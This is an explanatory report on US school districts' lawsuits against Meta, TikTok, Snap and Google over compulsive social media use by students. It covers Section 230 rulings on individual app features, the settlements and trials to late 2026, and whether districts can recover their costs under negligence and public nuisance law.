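# School district public nuisance suits against Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google

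## What did Seattle and other school districts sue over, and where do the cases stand?

Since January 2023, more than 1,000 public school districts in the United States have sued Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram), TikTok, Snap (Snapchat) and Google (YouTube). The districts allege that the companies designed their apps to make children use them compulsively, and that schools have had to pay counselors, spend time on discipline and lose teaching time as a result. Their best-known claim is public nuisance, an old legal doctrine that governments have also used against the makers of cigarettes, opioids and e-cigarettes. No district's case has reached a jury, though the companies have begun to settle.

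### Seattle's complaint

Seattle Public Schools filed the first of these suits. Its 91-page complaint, filed in federal court on January 6, 2023, named the companies behind TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, YouTube and Snapchat, as the Associated Press reported in *Seattle's schools are suing tech giants for harming young people's mental health* (2023). Seattle alleged that the companies had created a public nuisance by targeting their products at children. It said the apps had worsened anxiety, depression, disordered eating and cyberbullying, and that schools had to respond by hiring mental health staff, writing lessons about social media and training teachers.

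Many US courts define a public nuisance as "an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public," following the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American case law. Someone who blocks a highway or fouls a town's water interferes with a right everyone shares, and the districts argue that someone who harms public health does too. Washington's statute is looser. It covers unlawful acts and neglected duties that "annoy, injure or endanger the safety, health, comfort, or repose" of a considerable number of people, according to Johnson (2023), in *Seattle public schools' lawsuit against media giants like TikTok, Instagram and Facebook*. That breadth attracts plaintiffs because the definition can still apply to smartphones, though it was written long before they existed, but it also gives judges little help in deciding where liability ends.

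A court that finds a public nuisance can order abatement, a remedy that ends the nuisance or pays to undo it. Damages instead compensate for past losses. Seattle sought both, asking for an order to stop the nuisance, damages, and money for prevention education and for treating excessive use of social media.

The suit looked unlikely to succeed, partly because of Section 230, the 1996 US law that bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of content supplied by others. Seattle's lawyers wrote that they were suing over the companies' own conduct, not over what users had posted. But their example of that conduct was recommending harmful content, such as pro-anorexia posts, which made the argument easier to attack. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, the industry's trade association, told Johnson that nobody would sue a bookshop because an employee recommended a book that upset a teenager.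 The comparison has some force against a claim about recommendations, but much less against claims that an app never reaches a stopping point or sends notifications in the middle of the night, which the districts later emphasized more. The Supreme Court was due to consider recommendation algorithms the next month in *Gonzalez v. Google*, but it decided that case without ruling on Section 230, which left the question to lower courts.

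The suit also faced doubts about causation. Seattle reported an average rise of 30% from 2009 to 2019 in the number of its students who had felt so sad or hopeless, almost every day for two weeks or more, that they stopped some of their usual activities. The pandemic can't explain that rise, because it came later, but many other explanations remain. Szabo replied that the district's graduation rate had been rising since 2019. That is weak evidence, because students can graduate and still have needed a counselor, which is part of what Seattle wants the companies to pay for. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had a better objection. He said that social media helps some teenagers as well as harming others, and that nobody knows what the rate of distress would have been without it. Josh Golin of Fairplay, a nonprofit that campaigns against marketing to children, answered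 that benefits to some students don't erase serious harm to others. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer Goldman. If the apps also keep some students from needing a counselor, a school's extra cost is what remains after subtracting those savings, and a before-and-after survey can't measure that.

Other districts followed Seattle, starting three days later with Kent, to its south. They had little to lose. A private law firm had taken Seattle's case on contingency, so it would earn a fee only if the case succeeded. The districts also had a recent model in the suits against the e-cigarette company Juul. In December 2022 Juul agreed to pay a reported $1.2 billion to settle thousands of these suits, and local governments and school districts had brought 1,400 of them. The number of districts suing is therefore poor evidence of the strength of their claims.

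### One judge in Oakland, another in Los Angeles

Families were already suing the same companies over harm to their children. In October 2022, the federal courts began assigning those cases to one judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, in Oakland, California, and the school districts' cases later joined them. In this multidistrict litigation, known as MDL 3047, the judge handles the shared pretrial work for similar suits from around the country, while each suit keeps its own plaintiff and its own state's law. The proceeding held 3,137 cases in August 2026, according to *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026). The cases run on four tracks, for individual children and parents, school districts, 29 state attorneys general, and Native American tribes.

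Nearly 3,000 more cases are in California's state courts, grouped under a similar procedure called a Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP). Judge Carolyn Kuhl oversees it in Los Angeles. The two judges hear many of the same arguments from the same companies, but neither judge's rulings bind the other, so they can decide the same issue differently.

In both courts the companies have two main chances to end a claim before a jury hears it. The first is a motion to dismiss, in which they argue that the claim fails legally even if every alleged fact is true. The second is summary judgment, when the judge decides whether the evidence leaves anything for a jury to settle, after the two sides have exchanged documents and questioned witnesses.

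No court can try thousands of cases one by one, so judges choose a few, called bellwethers, to try first as a test of how juries may treat the rest. A bellwether verdict binds only the parties to that case, but it can inform settlement talks in the others. Judge Gonzalez Rogers picked eleven bellwethers, five of them personal injury suits and six from school districts. The six districts are Breathitt County in Kentucky, Tucson in Arizona, Charleston County in South Carolina, Irvington in New Jersey, DeKalb County in Georgia and Harford County in Maryland. The companies sought summary judgment against all six on the same day, according to *Federal Multidistrict Litigation and Social Media Addiction* from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

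### What the districts allege together

On December 19, 2023 the districts in the MDL filed a master complaint, a shared document that sets out their common allegations so that each district need not write its own version. They amended it on March 27, 2024. It has 316 pages of general allegations, and more about each company. The claims rest on the laws of nineteen states, from Alaska to Virginia. (Washington, Seattle's own state, is not among them.)

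In addition to public nuisance, the districts allege negligence, claiming that the companies owed them a duty of reasonable care and caused their losses by breaching it. Negligence depends on how carefully the companies behaved, while public nuisance depends on whether the public has suffered an unreasonable interference with a right it shares, so a district could in principle win on one claim and lose on the other.

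Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarized the districts' theory in three parts in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She mostly denied the motion. Because she was ruling on a motion to dismiss, she took the allegations as true and did not test them.

The districts first allege that the companies deliberately designed their platforms to foster compulsive use. They describe the effects in terms of addiction, such as cravings, growing tolerance, withdrawal, and failed attempts to cut down. They attribute these effects to feeds with no beginning or end, notifications that arrive at times and in clusters that draw users back, and accounts that are harder to delete than to open. They object just as much to the lack of safeguards such as serious age checks, working parental controls, and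 a block on use during school hours or late at night.

Next comes money. The districts say they had to divert staff and funds to deal with what compulsive use did to their students, and the judge's order reproduces nineteen kinds of cost, among them:

- staff time spent confiscating phones and other devices
- additional counselors and other mental health staff
- magnetic pouches and other barriers that keep phones out of students' hands
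- repairs to property that students damaged while taking part in viral challenges
- new teaching plans for students with shorter attention spans

Some of these costs are easier to trace to the apps than others. Phone pouches are clearly connected to phones, but not to any one company. The repairs are linked to a TikTok challenge called "devious licks," in which students filmed themselves vandalizing school bathrooms, but the students did the damage themselves. The cost of counselors is the hardest to trace. The districts cite 41% of public schools adding staff to focus on student mental health, but that figure doesn't separate social media from other reasons for hiring them.

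Finally, the districts allege that the companies targeted schools deliberately, and they quote internal documents, most of them Meta's. One line from Meta reads "Winning Teens = Winning High Schools," and a presentation that Mark Zuckerberg allegedly reviewed described high school as "the key driver of U.S. teen social activity." Facebook's researchers found that users at schools where more than 75% of students used the service spent 22% more time on it than users at schools where 5% to 30% did. Instagram's staff discussed their ability to tell when teenagers opened the app at school, and which school it was. Instagram also worked with the National PTA, the parent-teacher association, to include its guide for parents in 500 back-to-school nights.

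This evidence helps the districts answer the companies' principal argument in 2024, which was that a school's losses are too remote from an app's design for the law to redress. A company that studied teenagers school by school will find it harder to say that it could not have foreseen effects on schools. But showing that a company could have foreseen an effect does not prove that the company caused it, and none of these documents shows how much any district spent.

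### The companies' answer

All four companies dispute the accusations. In January 2026, as the first Los Angeles case approached trial, a Google spokesperson called the allegations against YouTube "simply not true," and Meta said it was confident the evidence would show its long commitment to supporting young people (Education Week, 2026). The companies point to parental tools, screen time limits, break reminders, and Instagram accounts that are private by default for teenagers. Meta's head of safety, Antigone Davis, said in 2023 that the company finds over 99% of the suicide, self-harm and eating disorder content it acts on before anyone reports it.

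That last number is a share of the content Meta caught, so it cannot show how much Meta missed. It also concerns posts, while the districts complain mostly about design. The safety tools are more relevant because they bear directly on whether the companies took reasonable care. They don't settle whether the apps raised schools' costs, and Goldman's 2023 argument is still the companies' better one on that question. Goldman's view of the litigation has since changed, and in August 2026 he told Bansal that social media in its present form "will not survive the legal onslaught."

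### Where the cases stand in December 2026

Plaintiffs' lawyers said in May 2026 that 1,200 school districts remained in the litigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit* (2026). More have joined since, and Santa Barbara's district decided in September to join, as Green (2026) reported in *Santa Barbara School District Joins Lawsuit Against Social Media Sites*. Breathitt County's suit was due to be the first from a school district to go before a jury, in June, but all four companies settled it in May for a total of $27 million. The trial results so far therefore come from suits by individuals and states, and are only indirect evidence of how a school district would fare.

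In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury in the JCCP awarded $6 million to Kaley G.M., a young woman who said she had become addicted to the companies' apps as a child. Meta was ordered to pay $4.2 million and Google $1.8 million. Half of the total was punitive damages, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge sets two new social media addiction trials for 2027* (2026). The trial court later refused to throw out the verdict, as Law360 reported in *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and both companies are appealing. The verdict supports one part of the districts' argument, that these products can injure a child, but the jury did not have to consider who should pay a school's bills.

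Every Los Angeles case since then has ended without a verdict. A second plaintiff, R.K.C., was due for trial in July, but he settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap and dropped his claims against Meta without receiving anything. Judge Kuhl then scheduled a joint trial for two teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., to begin on October 28. By the end of that week only Meta and Snap were left as defendants. Meta settled on October 30, during jury selection, and Snap settled on November 2, before a jury heard any evidence, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026).

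The states' case against Meta got further, going to trial in Oakland on August 18, 2026. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey tried claims under their consumer protection laws, and all 29 states claimed that Meta had illegally collected data from children under 13. The jury was advisory, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers was to make the final ruling, but Meta agreed to settle on August 26 before she did. Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other major social media companies adopt comparable protections for young users, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). Some accounts put the total at about $18 billion because they include a separate agreement with Texas.

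The settlement needed the judge's approval, which was still pending on September 10, according to the Daily Journal. *Will Meta's mega-settlement change social media?*, an article from the University of Georgia's Terry College of Business, says the court approved it, presumably after that date. The settlement does not directly affect the school districts' suits, according to *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, D.C. Some of its terms overlap with what the districts want. Meta (2026) listed daily time limits that teenagers can't switch off, default blocks at night, and muted notifications during school hours. New Mexico stayed outside the federal proceeding and won a nuisance judgment against Meta in its own state court.

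Tucson is the next district due for trial in the MDL, in February 2027. Bansal lists Charleston County for the same month. In Los Angeles, Judge Kuhl has set March 16, 2027 for the three cases left from the first group of individual plaintiffs, and August 6 for one or more from a newer group of eight.

Google may settle before Tucson's case goes to trial in February. In mid-November all four companies were still defendants and were arguing over which witnesses could testify, as Law360 reported in *TikTok Backs School District In MDL Trial Witness Fight*. Within days, *YouTube could pay $3 billion to settle social media addiction lawsuits* (Campbell, 2026) reported that YouTube might pay that amount to settle the districts' suits. On November 23 the company was still finalizing the deal, according to Claims Journal's *YouTube Finalizing Multibillion-Dollar Settlement With Schools Over Social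 Media Addiction Claims* (2026). Shared evenly among 1,200 districts, $3 billion would come to $2.5 million each, before lawyers' fees. If only YouTube settled, Tucson's claims against Meta, TikTok and Snap would still go to trial.

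## Which claims about app design survive Section 230 and the First Amendment?

Judge Gonzalez Rogers has let the school districts sue over some app features, such as weak age checks and poor parental controls, but not over others, including the endless feed and the algorithm that fills it. If Tucson's case against Meta, TikTok and Snap reaches a jury, the jurors will judge only the features she allowed. The districts blame the excluded features for much of the compulsive use they describe, so their case now depends heavily on how much harm they can trace to the remaining ones.

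### One question for each feature

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California first ruled on the features on November 14, 2023, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, which addressed the individual plaintiffs' claims. The companies argued that Section 230 and the First Amendment barred the entire complaint, and the plaintiffs replied that Section 230 barred none of it. The judge rejected both positions as "all or nothing" and considered the features one at a time.

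For Section 230, the judge used a test from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Under this test, protection depends on the duty that the plaintiff says the company broke. It isn't enough that the harm would not have happened without users' posts. So the judge asked whether the company could fix each feature without changing how it publishes other people's content. If it could, she asked a similar question under the First Amendment, which also protects the company's own speech.

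The model for this was the Ninth Circuit's 2021 decision in *Lemmon v. Snap*. Snapchat had a filter that showed the user's speed, and many users believed that Snap would reward them for passing 100 miles per hour. Parents sued after their children, one of whom had the filter open, died in a crash at more than 100 miles per hour. The court let the suit proceed because Snap could have removed the filter without altering anything its users posted.

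Gonzalez Rogers sorted the features in the individuals' complaint as follows.

| Feature | Can plaintiffs sue over the design? | The judge's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weak age verification | Yes | Companies could use a child's age to alert parents |
| Poor parental controls and notifications | Yes | Parents could limit use without any change to what companies publish |
| No optional limits on session length | Yes | Users would choose to see less |
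| Obstacles to deleting an account | Yes | Deleting an account has no direct connection to content |
| Appearance filters, and no labels on filtered images | Yes | A filter can harm a child who never posts the image |
| Poor tools for reporting child sexual abuse material | Yes | Companies could pass reports to the authorities |
| Endless feeds and autoplay | No (Section 230) | Companies would have to publish less |
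| Default time limits, and blocks at night or in school hours | No (Section 230) | Companies would have to publish less |
| Algorithms that promote engagement | No (Section 230) | Deciding what to show, when and to whom is publishing |
| Timing and clustering of notifications about other users' content | No (Section 230) | The alerts are part of publishing that content |
| Short or disappearing posts, and private messages | No (Section 230) | Length and duration are editorial choices, and sending a private message is still publishing |
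| Recommending children's accounts to adult strangers | No (Section 230) | A profile is content that a user supplied |
| Publishing children's locations | No (Section 230) | Users supply the location |
| Timing and clustering of a company's own notifications | No (First Amendment) | A company may choose when to speak |

She later named the surviving features "Actionable Defects."

The plaintiffs' best argument against this sorting was that they objected only to "attention farming," in which algorithms pick whatever will keep a child watching longest, and not to any particular video or post. They alleged that TikTok's system relied less on what a video was about than on how long the user had watched others. The judge answered that the motive makes no difference if the act is publishing. She reasoned that otherwise any website that made money by holding its users' interest would lose its protection.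 Her reading of the statute is persuasive, since newspapers also choose their front pages to sell copies, but it means that plaintiffs can't base a design claim on the part of the app that decides what a child sees next.

Some of her other distinctions are very fine. An Oregon court had allowed a suit against Omegle, a site that paired strangers for video chats, for matching a girl with a man who abused her. Although the danger to the child is much the same, Gonzalez Rogers distinguished that case from the claim about Snapchat's "quick add" tool because no content existed when Omegle made the match, whereas "quick add" recommends a profile that a user has already written.

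The individual plaintiffs also faced the companies' argument that their apps were services, while product liability law covers only products. This issue matters less to the districts. The judge again refused to give one answer for a whole app. She followed the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a later version of the summary of American law that many courts use for nuisance. It defines a product as tangible personal property, or something distributed and used in a sufficiently similar way. Ideas are not products, and in a 1991 case the Ninth Circuit had refused to apply product liability to a mushroom guide whose readers fell severely ill after relying on it.

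The judge let the individual plaintiffs treat parental controls and session limits as products because she found that parental controls resemble the child locks on medicine bottles and session limits resemble timers and alarms. She was not persuaded by the plaintiffs' comparison between downloading an app and buying a container from the Container Store. The school districts claim negligence and public nuisance, so they don't need to show that an app is a product.

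### An optional timer and an endless feed

Timers and endless feeds both affect how long a child stays on an app, but only the claim about timers survives. A company could add a timer that lets a teenager stop after an hour and still publish every post to anyone who wanted to keep going. The judge held that the claim about endless feeds is barred because giving a feed an end would "necessarily require defendants to publish less third-party content."

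A working timer also reduces the number of posts a teenager sees, so the amount of content can't explain the difference. A better justification for the distinction is that the user makes the choice. That fits Section 230, whose stated aims include encouraging technologies that "maximize user control" over the information people receive.

The judge's reasoning about the feed, that a fix would make the company publish less, is less secure. A feed could pause after every twenty posts until the user presses a button for more. The company would still publish every post, and the user would still decide how many to read. The companies could reply that arranging posts on a page is an editorial decision, which is probably right under the Ninth Circuit's broad definition of publishing. But that argument protects the feed because the fix would change how the company publishes, not how much.

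Default limits are the hardest case, and the judge seems to have had trouble placing them. A limit that is on from the start, but that a teenager can switch off, also leaves the choice to the user. In 2023 she listed default limits among the barred features, then later in the same order listed them among the features that survived and compared them to alarms. In October 2024 she again put them on both lists. By February 2026 she listed them only as barred, and she did not discuss the discrepancy.

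Meta's settlement with the states includes default limits, so they are evidently feasible. But the settlement doesn't decide whether Section 230 protects a company that refuses to adopt them.

### The same limits for school districts

The districts argued that they, unlike the individual plaintiffs, should be able to challenge every feature because negligence and public nuisance are not product claims. In October 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument because the districts blamed the same conduct as the individuals and alleged that it caused harm in the same way. The districts could proceed on the effects of compulsive use itself, but not on the effects of what students saw or how the companies chose to publish it.

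The judge treated the state attorneys general similarly but left them a shorter list of features. Their design claims against Meta could cover only appearance-altering features, features for restricting time, and Instagram's "multiple accounts" function, according to the court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The judge attributed that list partly to the scope of the two sides' briefs, so a feature's absence doesn't always mean that the law protects it.

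The districts also allege failure to warn, meaning that the companies knew of a risk and didn't tell those exposed to it. In 2023 the companies had not explained how Section 230 applied to such claims, and the judge thought a company could meet a duty to warn without changing anything it published. In October 2024 she again declined to dismiss these claims, whether the alleged risk of addiction came from the platform as a whole or from a single feature, even one the districts could not otherwise sue over.

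### How Breathitt County linked the surviving features to compulsive use

The first real test of the surviving features came on February 9, 2026, when the judge refused to end Breathitt County's case before trial (*Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Breathitt, a rural Kentucky district, tied its losses to weak age verification and parental controls, inadequate help with limiting screen time, and obstacles to leaving the apps, but not to filters or the reporting of abuse material.

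Kentucky law helped Breathitt because a defendant's conduct must be a "substantial factor" in causing the harm but need not be the main cause, and a jury can infer the link from circumstantial evidence. Breathitt offered evidence that the companies knew their tools were weak, and evidence that its own students used the apps compulsively. A jury would have had to infer that better tools would have reduced that use.

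Instagram had no parental controls until 2022, and Facebook had none until 2023. Enrollment was 0.38% of youth accounts on Instagram and 0.15% on Facebook. About 0.33% of teenage Snapchat users had adopted its parental tool, Family Center, which an internal document described as "extremely hard to find." These figures are good evidence that the controls made little difference as designed, but weaker evidence that better controls would have changed much in Breathitt, because some parents would not have used those either.

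Age verification offers a more direct link. In a 2021 survey, 19.2% of Breathitt's sixth graders said they checked social media every couple of minutes, and another 13.7% said every 10 to 15 minutes. Most sixth graders are under 13, the minimum age for an account under Meta's rules. The judge reasoned that a jury could infer that proper age checks would have kept such children off the apps.

That inference fits poorly with her 2023 ruling. The companies had relied on *Doe v. MySpace*, in which another federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred a claim that a site should have used age checks to limit children's access. Gonzalez Rogers said the case didn't bind her and was different because the companies could use age checks for other purposes, such as notifying parents. Breathitt's theory that checks would have kept children out is closer to the claim that failed in *MySpace*, which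 gives the companies a good argument for a future appeal.

The evidence on screen time has a different weakness. It suggests that the companies should have turned limits on by default, but the districts can sue only over the lack of optional limits. YouTube's break reminders were off by default. Breathitt offered evidence that Meta had decided against an opt-out time limit on Instagram because it feared losing growth and engagement, and Meta projected that more than 99% of teenage users would not use the optional version. If that projection was right, adding an optional limit would have done little. The judge avoided this difficulty by describing the surviving claim more broadly, as a failure to offer "adequate tools" for limiting time.

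The case on account deletion was weaker. Breathitt had evidence that Snapchat users could not deactivate an account from a phone and that Snap waited 30 days before deleting one. TikTok allegedly kept its deterrents to deletion despite requests from users struggling with addiction. But the judge cited no Breathitt student who had tried to leave and failed. She relied instead on general evidence of compulsive use, including a counselor's statement that she spent most of her day dealing with social media's effects on students.

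### The companies' objection about mixed evidence

The companies objected that nearly all of this evidence mixed the effects of protected and unprotected features. A counselor who sees an exhausted student can't tell whether the student stayed up because of the algorithm, a friend's messages or the lack of a parental lock. The companies argued that the court should not consider expert opinions that did not separate these effects, citing antitrust and patent cases in which courts had required experts to do so.

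Gonzalez Rogers declined to adopt that requirement. She wrote that those cases rested on principles specific to their fields, and that Kentucky's standard allows for several causes at once. She treated the problem mostly as one to handle at trial under Federal Rule of Evidence 403, which lets a judge exclude evidence when the risk of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value.

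Her answer is sound but incomplete. A plaintiff who can prove that one of several causes was substantial should not lose because the others were substantial too. But Breathitt still had to show that the surviving features made a substantial difference, and evidence of students' total social media use can't show that by itself. A jury that heard about both the feed and the missing timer might easily have blamed the timer's absence for harm the feed caused. The judge could have used Rule 403 to limit this risk somewhat, but the case settled, so no jury tried to separate the effects.

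### Warnings about risks the companies knew of

The February order also narrowed the warning claims that the judge had left open in 2024, relying on two Ninth Circuit decisions. In *Doe v. Internet Brands*, two men had used a modeling website to lure women to fake auditions and assault them. A victim could sue the site for failing to warn her, because it had learned of the scheme from an outside source and not by monitoring posts. In *Doe v. Grindr*, a 2025 case about a dating app, the court held that a company has no duty to warn users of "a general possibility of harm."

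The judge concluded that the districts can pursue failure-to-warn claims only where the duty to warn comes from a company's independent knowledge of a foreseeable risk. She found that Breathitt had enough evidence of such knowledge about specific features to go to trial.

She did not confine these claims to the Actionable Defects, even though both sides had raised that question at the hearing. So a district may be able to sue Meta for hiding what it knew about the effects of its endless feed, even if it can't sue over the feed itself. This is potentially the most valuable part of the order for the districts because it restores some of what Section 230 had removed.

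A warning claim still needs proof that a warning would have helped. The judge applied a presumption under Kentucky law that people heed warnings, which the companies could rebut. They pointed out that Breathitt kept using social media to reach parents and students after it sued. The judge found this inconclusive because the district, if warned, could have adopted its phone policies years earlier. It bought containers for storing phones during class only for the 2023–24 school year. The companies also objected that nobody had said what the warning should look like, but the judge replied that a jury need only decide whether there should have been one.

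### Other courts have been less selective

Judge Kuhl in Los Angeles ruled on immunity a month before Gonzalez Rogers did. Her order of October 13, 2023 held that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment blocked the allegations that the companies had designed their platforms to addict young people, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Addiction Suits Go On in California State Court* (2023). Both judges let the litigation continue, but the companies won much more in Oakland, where Gonzalez Rogers removed the feed and the algorithms from the design claims. Kuhl's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2026) later denied Meta summary judgment on Kaley G.M.'s negligence and failure-to-warn claims, which went to the jury that awarded $6 million. Because the federal design claims are narrower, that verdict is only a rough guide to what a federal jury would decide.

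Goldman, the Santa Clara law professor, thought both judges' rulings went too far. In *Court Dismisses School Districts' Lawsuits Over Social Media "Addiction"* (2024), a post about a later ruling, he wrote that he "vigorously" disagreed with them and wondered whether they would survive appeal.

The only state high court ruling so far went against Meta. On April 10, 2026, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that Section 230 did not bar the state's claims over Instagram's design, according to Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026). The court reasoned that the alleged harm came from the platform's design, not the content Meta published. The ruling doesn't bind Gonzalez Rogers, but it gives the districts an argument that she has barred too much.

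### What the Ninth Circuit has decided

The Ninth Circuit could reverse the district judge, and both sides can cite its decisions. The companies point out that it allowed *Lemmon* to proceed because Snap's duty was "fully independent" of its role in monitoring or publishing users' content. In *Grindr* it rejected negligent design claims because the features were not independent of that role. An endless feed looks more like the features in *Grindr* than the one in *Lemmon*, and the companies would say the same of some features whose claims survived.

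The districts prefer *Calise v. Meta* (2024), in which the court said it was "not enough" for Section 230 immunity that a claim stems from third-party content. But the court also held that Section 230 bars a claim if the duty would require a company to monitor such content, and on that basis it ruled out the plaintiffs' negligence claim while allowing a contract claim. By February 2026 Gonzalez Rogers considered this debate "largely moot" because she had already found the Actionable Defects independent enough of content.

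The companies have tried twice to get the Ninth Circuit to review her rulings before a trial. After the 2023 decision, they asked her to authorize an immediate appeal, arguing that courts had "repeatedly" held that Section 230 bars claims over many of the same features, according to MediaPost's *Social Platforms Want Appeals Court To Intervene In Battle Over Teen Addiction*, but she refused. When she ruled on the districts' and states' claims in 2024, Meta and TikTok appealed without asking her permission, and the plaintiffs cross-appealed over the claims she had barred over certain features.

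On August 10, 2026, eight days before the states' trial began, the Ninth Circuit dismissed all of these appeals in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). A party can normally appeal only after a final judgment. Meta argued for an exception because, in its view, Section 230 gives it immunity from suit, a right not to face trial at all, which an appeal after trial would come too late to protect. The court held that Section 230 is a defense to liability, so Meta can raise it again on appeal if it loses at trial. The judges read the statute's words "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law as overriding that law, not as guaranteeing that no trial will take place. They noted that Congress has used explicit language when it wanted to grant immunity from suit.

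The panel did not decide which features Section 230 protects. It noted that Gonzalez Rogers's rulings were not final even in her own court, since she had expressed "skepticism" about the "novel" warning theories and let them continue only "for now." That was her position in 2024, before she saw Breathitt's evidence.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticized the decision, arguing that services facing spurious legal threats will take down users' speech, filter it in advance or stop hosting it. The worry is more serious for a small forum than for Meta, because a defense that works only after a trial does little to help a company that can't afford the trial.

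The decision means that the lists of permitted and barred features will probably stand until someone loses a federal trial and appeals. Breathitt's settlement removed the first chance for such an appeal. The appeal from the Los Angeles verdict won't change the lists, because it goes through California's state courts, which can't overrule the federal judge in Oakland.

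## Can a school district recover the cost of harm to its students?

The two judges overseeing the litigation disagree, mainly about how far along a chain of consequences a company's liability should extend. In Oakland, Judge Gonzalez Rogers has let most of the districts' negligence claims go forward, along with their public nuisance claims under the laws of fifteen of nineteen states. In Los Angeles, Judge Kuhl dismissed the claims of four districts chosen to test the issue.

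### Whose loss is it?

The companies' strongest objection is that a school's loss is a derivative injury, meaning one suffered only because someone else was harmed. They argue that if an app injures a student, the student can sue, but the school that hires a counselor for the student can't.

The social media companies' best precedent is a tobacco case. Public hospital districts in Washington State sued cigarette makers for the unreimbursed cost of treating smokers, and the Ninth Circuit rejected their claim in 2001. Following *Holmes*, a 1992 Supreme Court case, the court considered whether more direct victims could sue, whether a court could work out how much of the loss the defendants had caused, and whether the defendants might have to pay twice for the same harm. Smokers could sue for themselves, and nobody could say how much less they would have smoked if the cigarette makers had been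 honest.

Gonzalez Rogers distinguished that case in her October 24, 2024 order in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In her view, the hospitals were passing on the cost of smokers' medical care, whereas no student pays for an extra school counselor. The districts' spending is their own loss, so a student who wins a personal injury suit won't recover the same money. She also noted that some courts don't apply the *Holmes* test, which comes from antitrust and racketeering law, to state-law claims.

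Her distinction works well for phone pouches and time spent on discipline, which no student would have bought, but less well for counseling. A counselor who treats a student's anxiety does something close to what the hospitals did, and the hospitals were also left with bills nobody else paid. The judge found support in a 2024 appeals court decision that let Mexico sue American gunmakers, partly over its extra spending on health care and courts. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2025, but on a different ground.

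The companies also said the districts' losses were too remote, calling the alleged chain of events a five-part "Rube Goldberg" sequence. The judge counted only one step between the companies' conduct and the loss: the apps' design caused a mental health crisis, and schools spent money to deal with it. She thought the companies could have foreseen this, partly because of what they allegedly knew. TikTok had acknowledged internally that it sent notifications during the school day. A middle school in Oakland had asked Facebook for a hotline to help its staff with problems caused by social media, and Meta noted in an internal report that the hotline would probably not be cheap.

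Goldman suggests several other causes that might have raised schools' costs, including the pandemic, school closures and the loss of places for students to gather. Gonzalez Rogers replied that competing causes are common in litigation and that it was too early to weigh them. That is a good reason not to dismiss a case, but a district still has to separate those causes at trial.

### A duty of care to schools

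A negligence claim also needs a duty of care. The states' tests vary, but the judge found that they all consider the relationship between the defendant's conduct and the plaintiff's injury, whether the injury was foreseeable, and public policy. On policy, the companies argued that a duty to schools would lead to suits from almost anyone affected by a troubled teenager. The judge called this "doomsday view" a dramatic overstatement because the companies had targeted schools specifically, so their conduct limited who could sue.

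Evidence that emerged later in the Breathitt County, Kentucky, case supports her on this point, at least against Meta. In 2015 a Meta employee wrote that the company should optimize for students "sneaking a look at your phone under your desk" during chemistry, according to the February 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Snap found that users added 47% more friends from group chats in back-to-school months. The evidence the order cites against YouTube is weaker. In 2013 its staff explored whether teachers could assign videos as homework, which shows an interest in schools but not obviously a plan to distract their students.

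Many states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, those that involve no injury or property damage. Gonzalez Rogers read this "economic loss" rule in several states as mainly meant to stop people from using negligence law to escape a contract's terms. The districts have no contract with the companies over these losses, so she did not let the rule block their claims.

She did exclude losses caused by other people's acts. A company is not responsible for users' dangerous challenges, threats or crimes just because it knows in general that they may happen. This removed claims for vandalized bathrooms and for investigating threats, unless a company took part itself. A district could still sue if TikTok or Snap created a filter that generated a specific dangerous challenge, or if Snap offered cash prizes for one. An algorithm's recommendation of a challenge video would not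 be enough to support a claim.

### Can an app be a public nuisance?

The judge addressed public nuisance on November 15, 2024, in another order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The companies argued that a nuisance must arise from the defendant's use of land. Past cases support them. The legal scholar Donald Gifford, whom the judge cites, read hundreds of cases going back to medieval times and found that public nuisance almost always involved land, usually the defendant's.

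But few of the nineteen states have made this a rule. The companies conceded that California and Indiana don't require a link to land, and that nine other states had not decided the question. They argued that a federal court should choose the narrower reading when state law is unclear, as some federal appeals courts have done. Gonzalez Rogers instead followed the judge in the Juul litigation, who had refused to treat a lack of precedent as a reason to dismiss. This choice determined the outcome in many of the states, and an appeals court could easily disagree with it.

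She dismissed the claims under Illinois and Rhode Island law because those states' supreme courts had expressed reluctance to extend nuisance beyond its traditional limits. She also dismissed the claims under South Carolina law because that state's supreme court lets individuals sue for public nuisance only over injury to their own property.

The companies next argued that harm from products belongs in product liability law, which has its own limits on who can recover. The Restatement (Third) of Torts calls nuisance "an inapt vehicle" for such claims and recommends legislation if other remedies are inadequate. The judge pointed out that both sides had switched positions, since the companies had insisted elsewhere that their apps were not products. She dismissed the Illinois and Rhode Island claims on this ground too, along with the claims from New Jersey, whose supreme court had rejected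 a nuisance suit against makers of lead paint.

For the other fifteen states, her best reason was that Meta can change Instagram at any time, whereas a paint maker can't change paint that has been on a wall for decades. That removes one of the main objections to using nuisance law against manufacturers, who often can't end the harm once they have sold the product. She was less convincing when she said that no state high court had formally excluded products from nuisance law. In a 2021 opioid case, Oklahoma's supreme court called nuisance "fundamentally ill-suited" to claims against manufacturers. Oklahoma law does not govern any of these claims, but that view is close to a formal exclusion.

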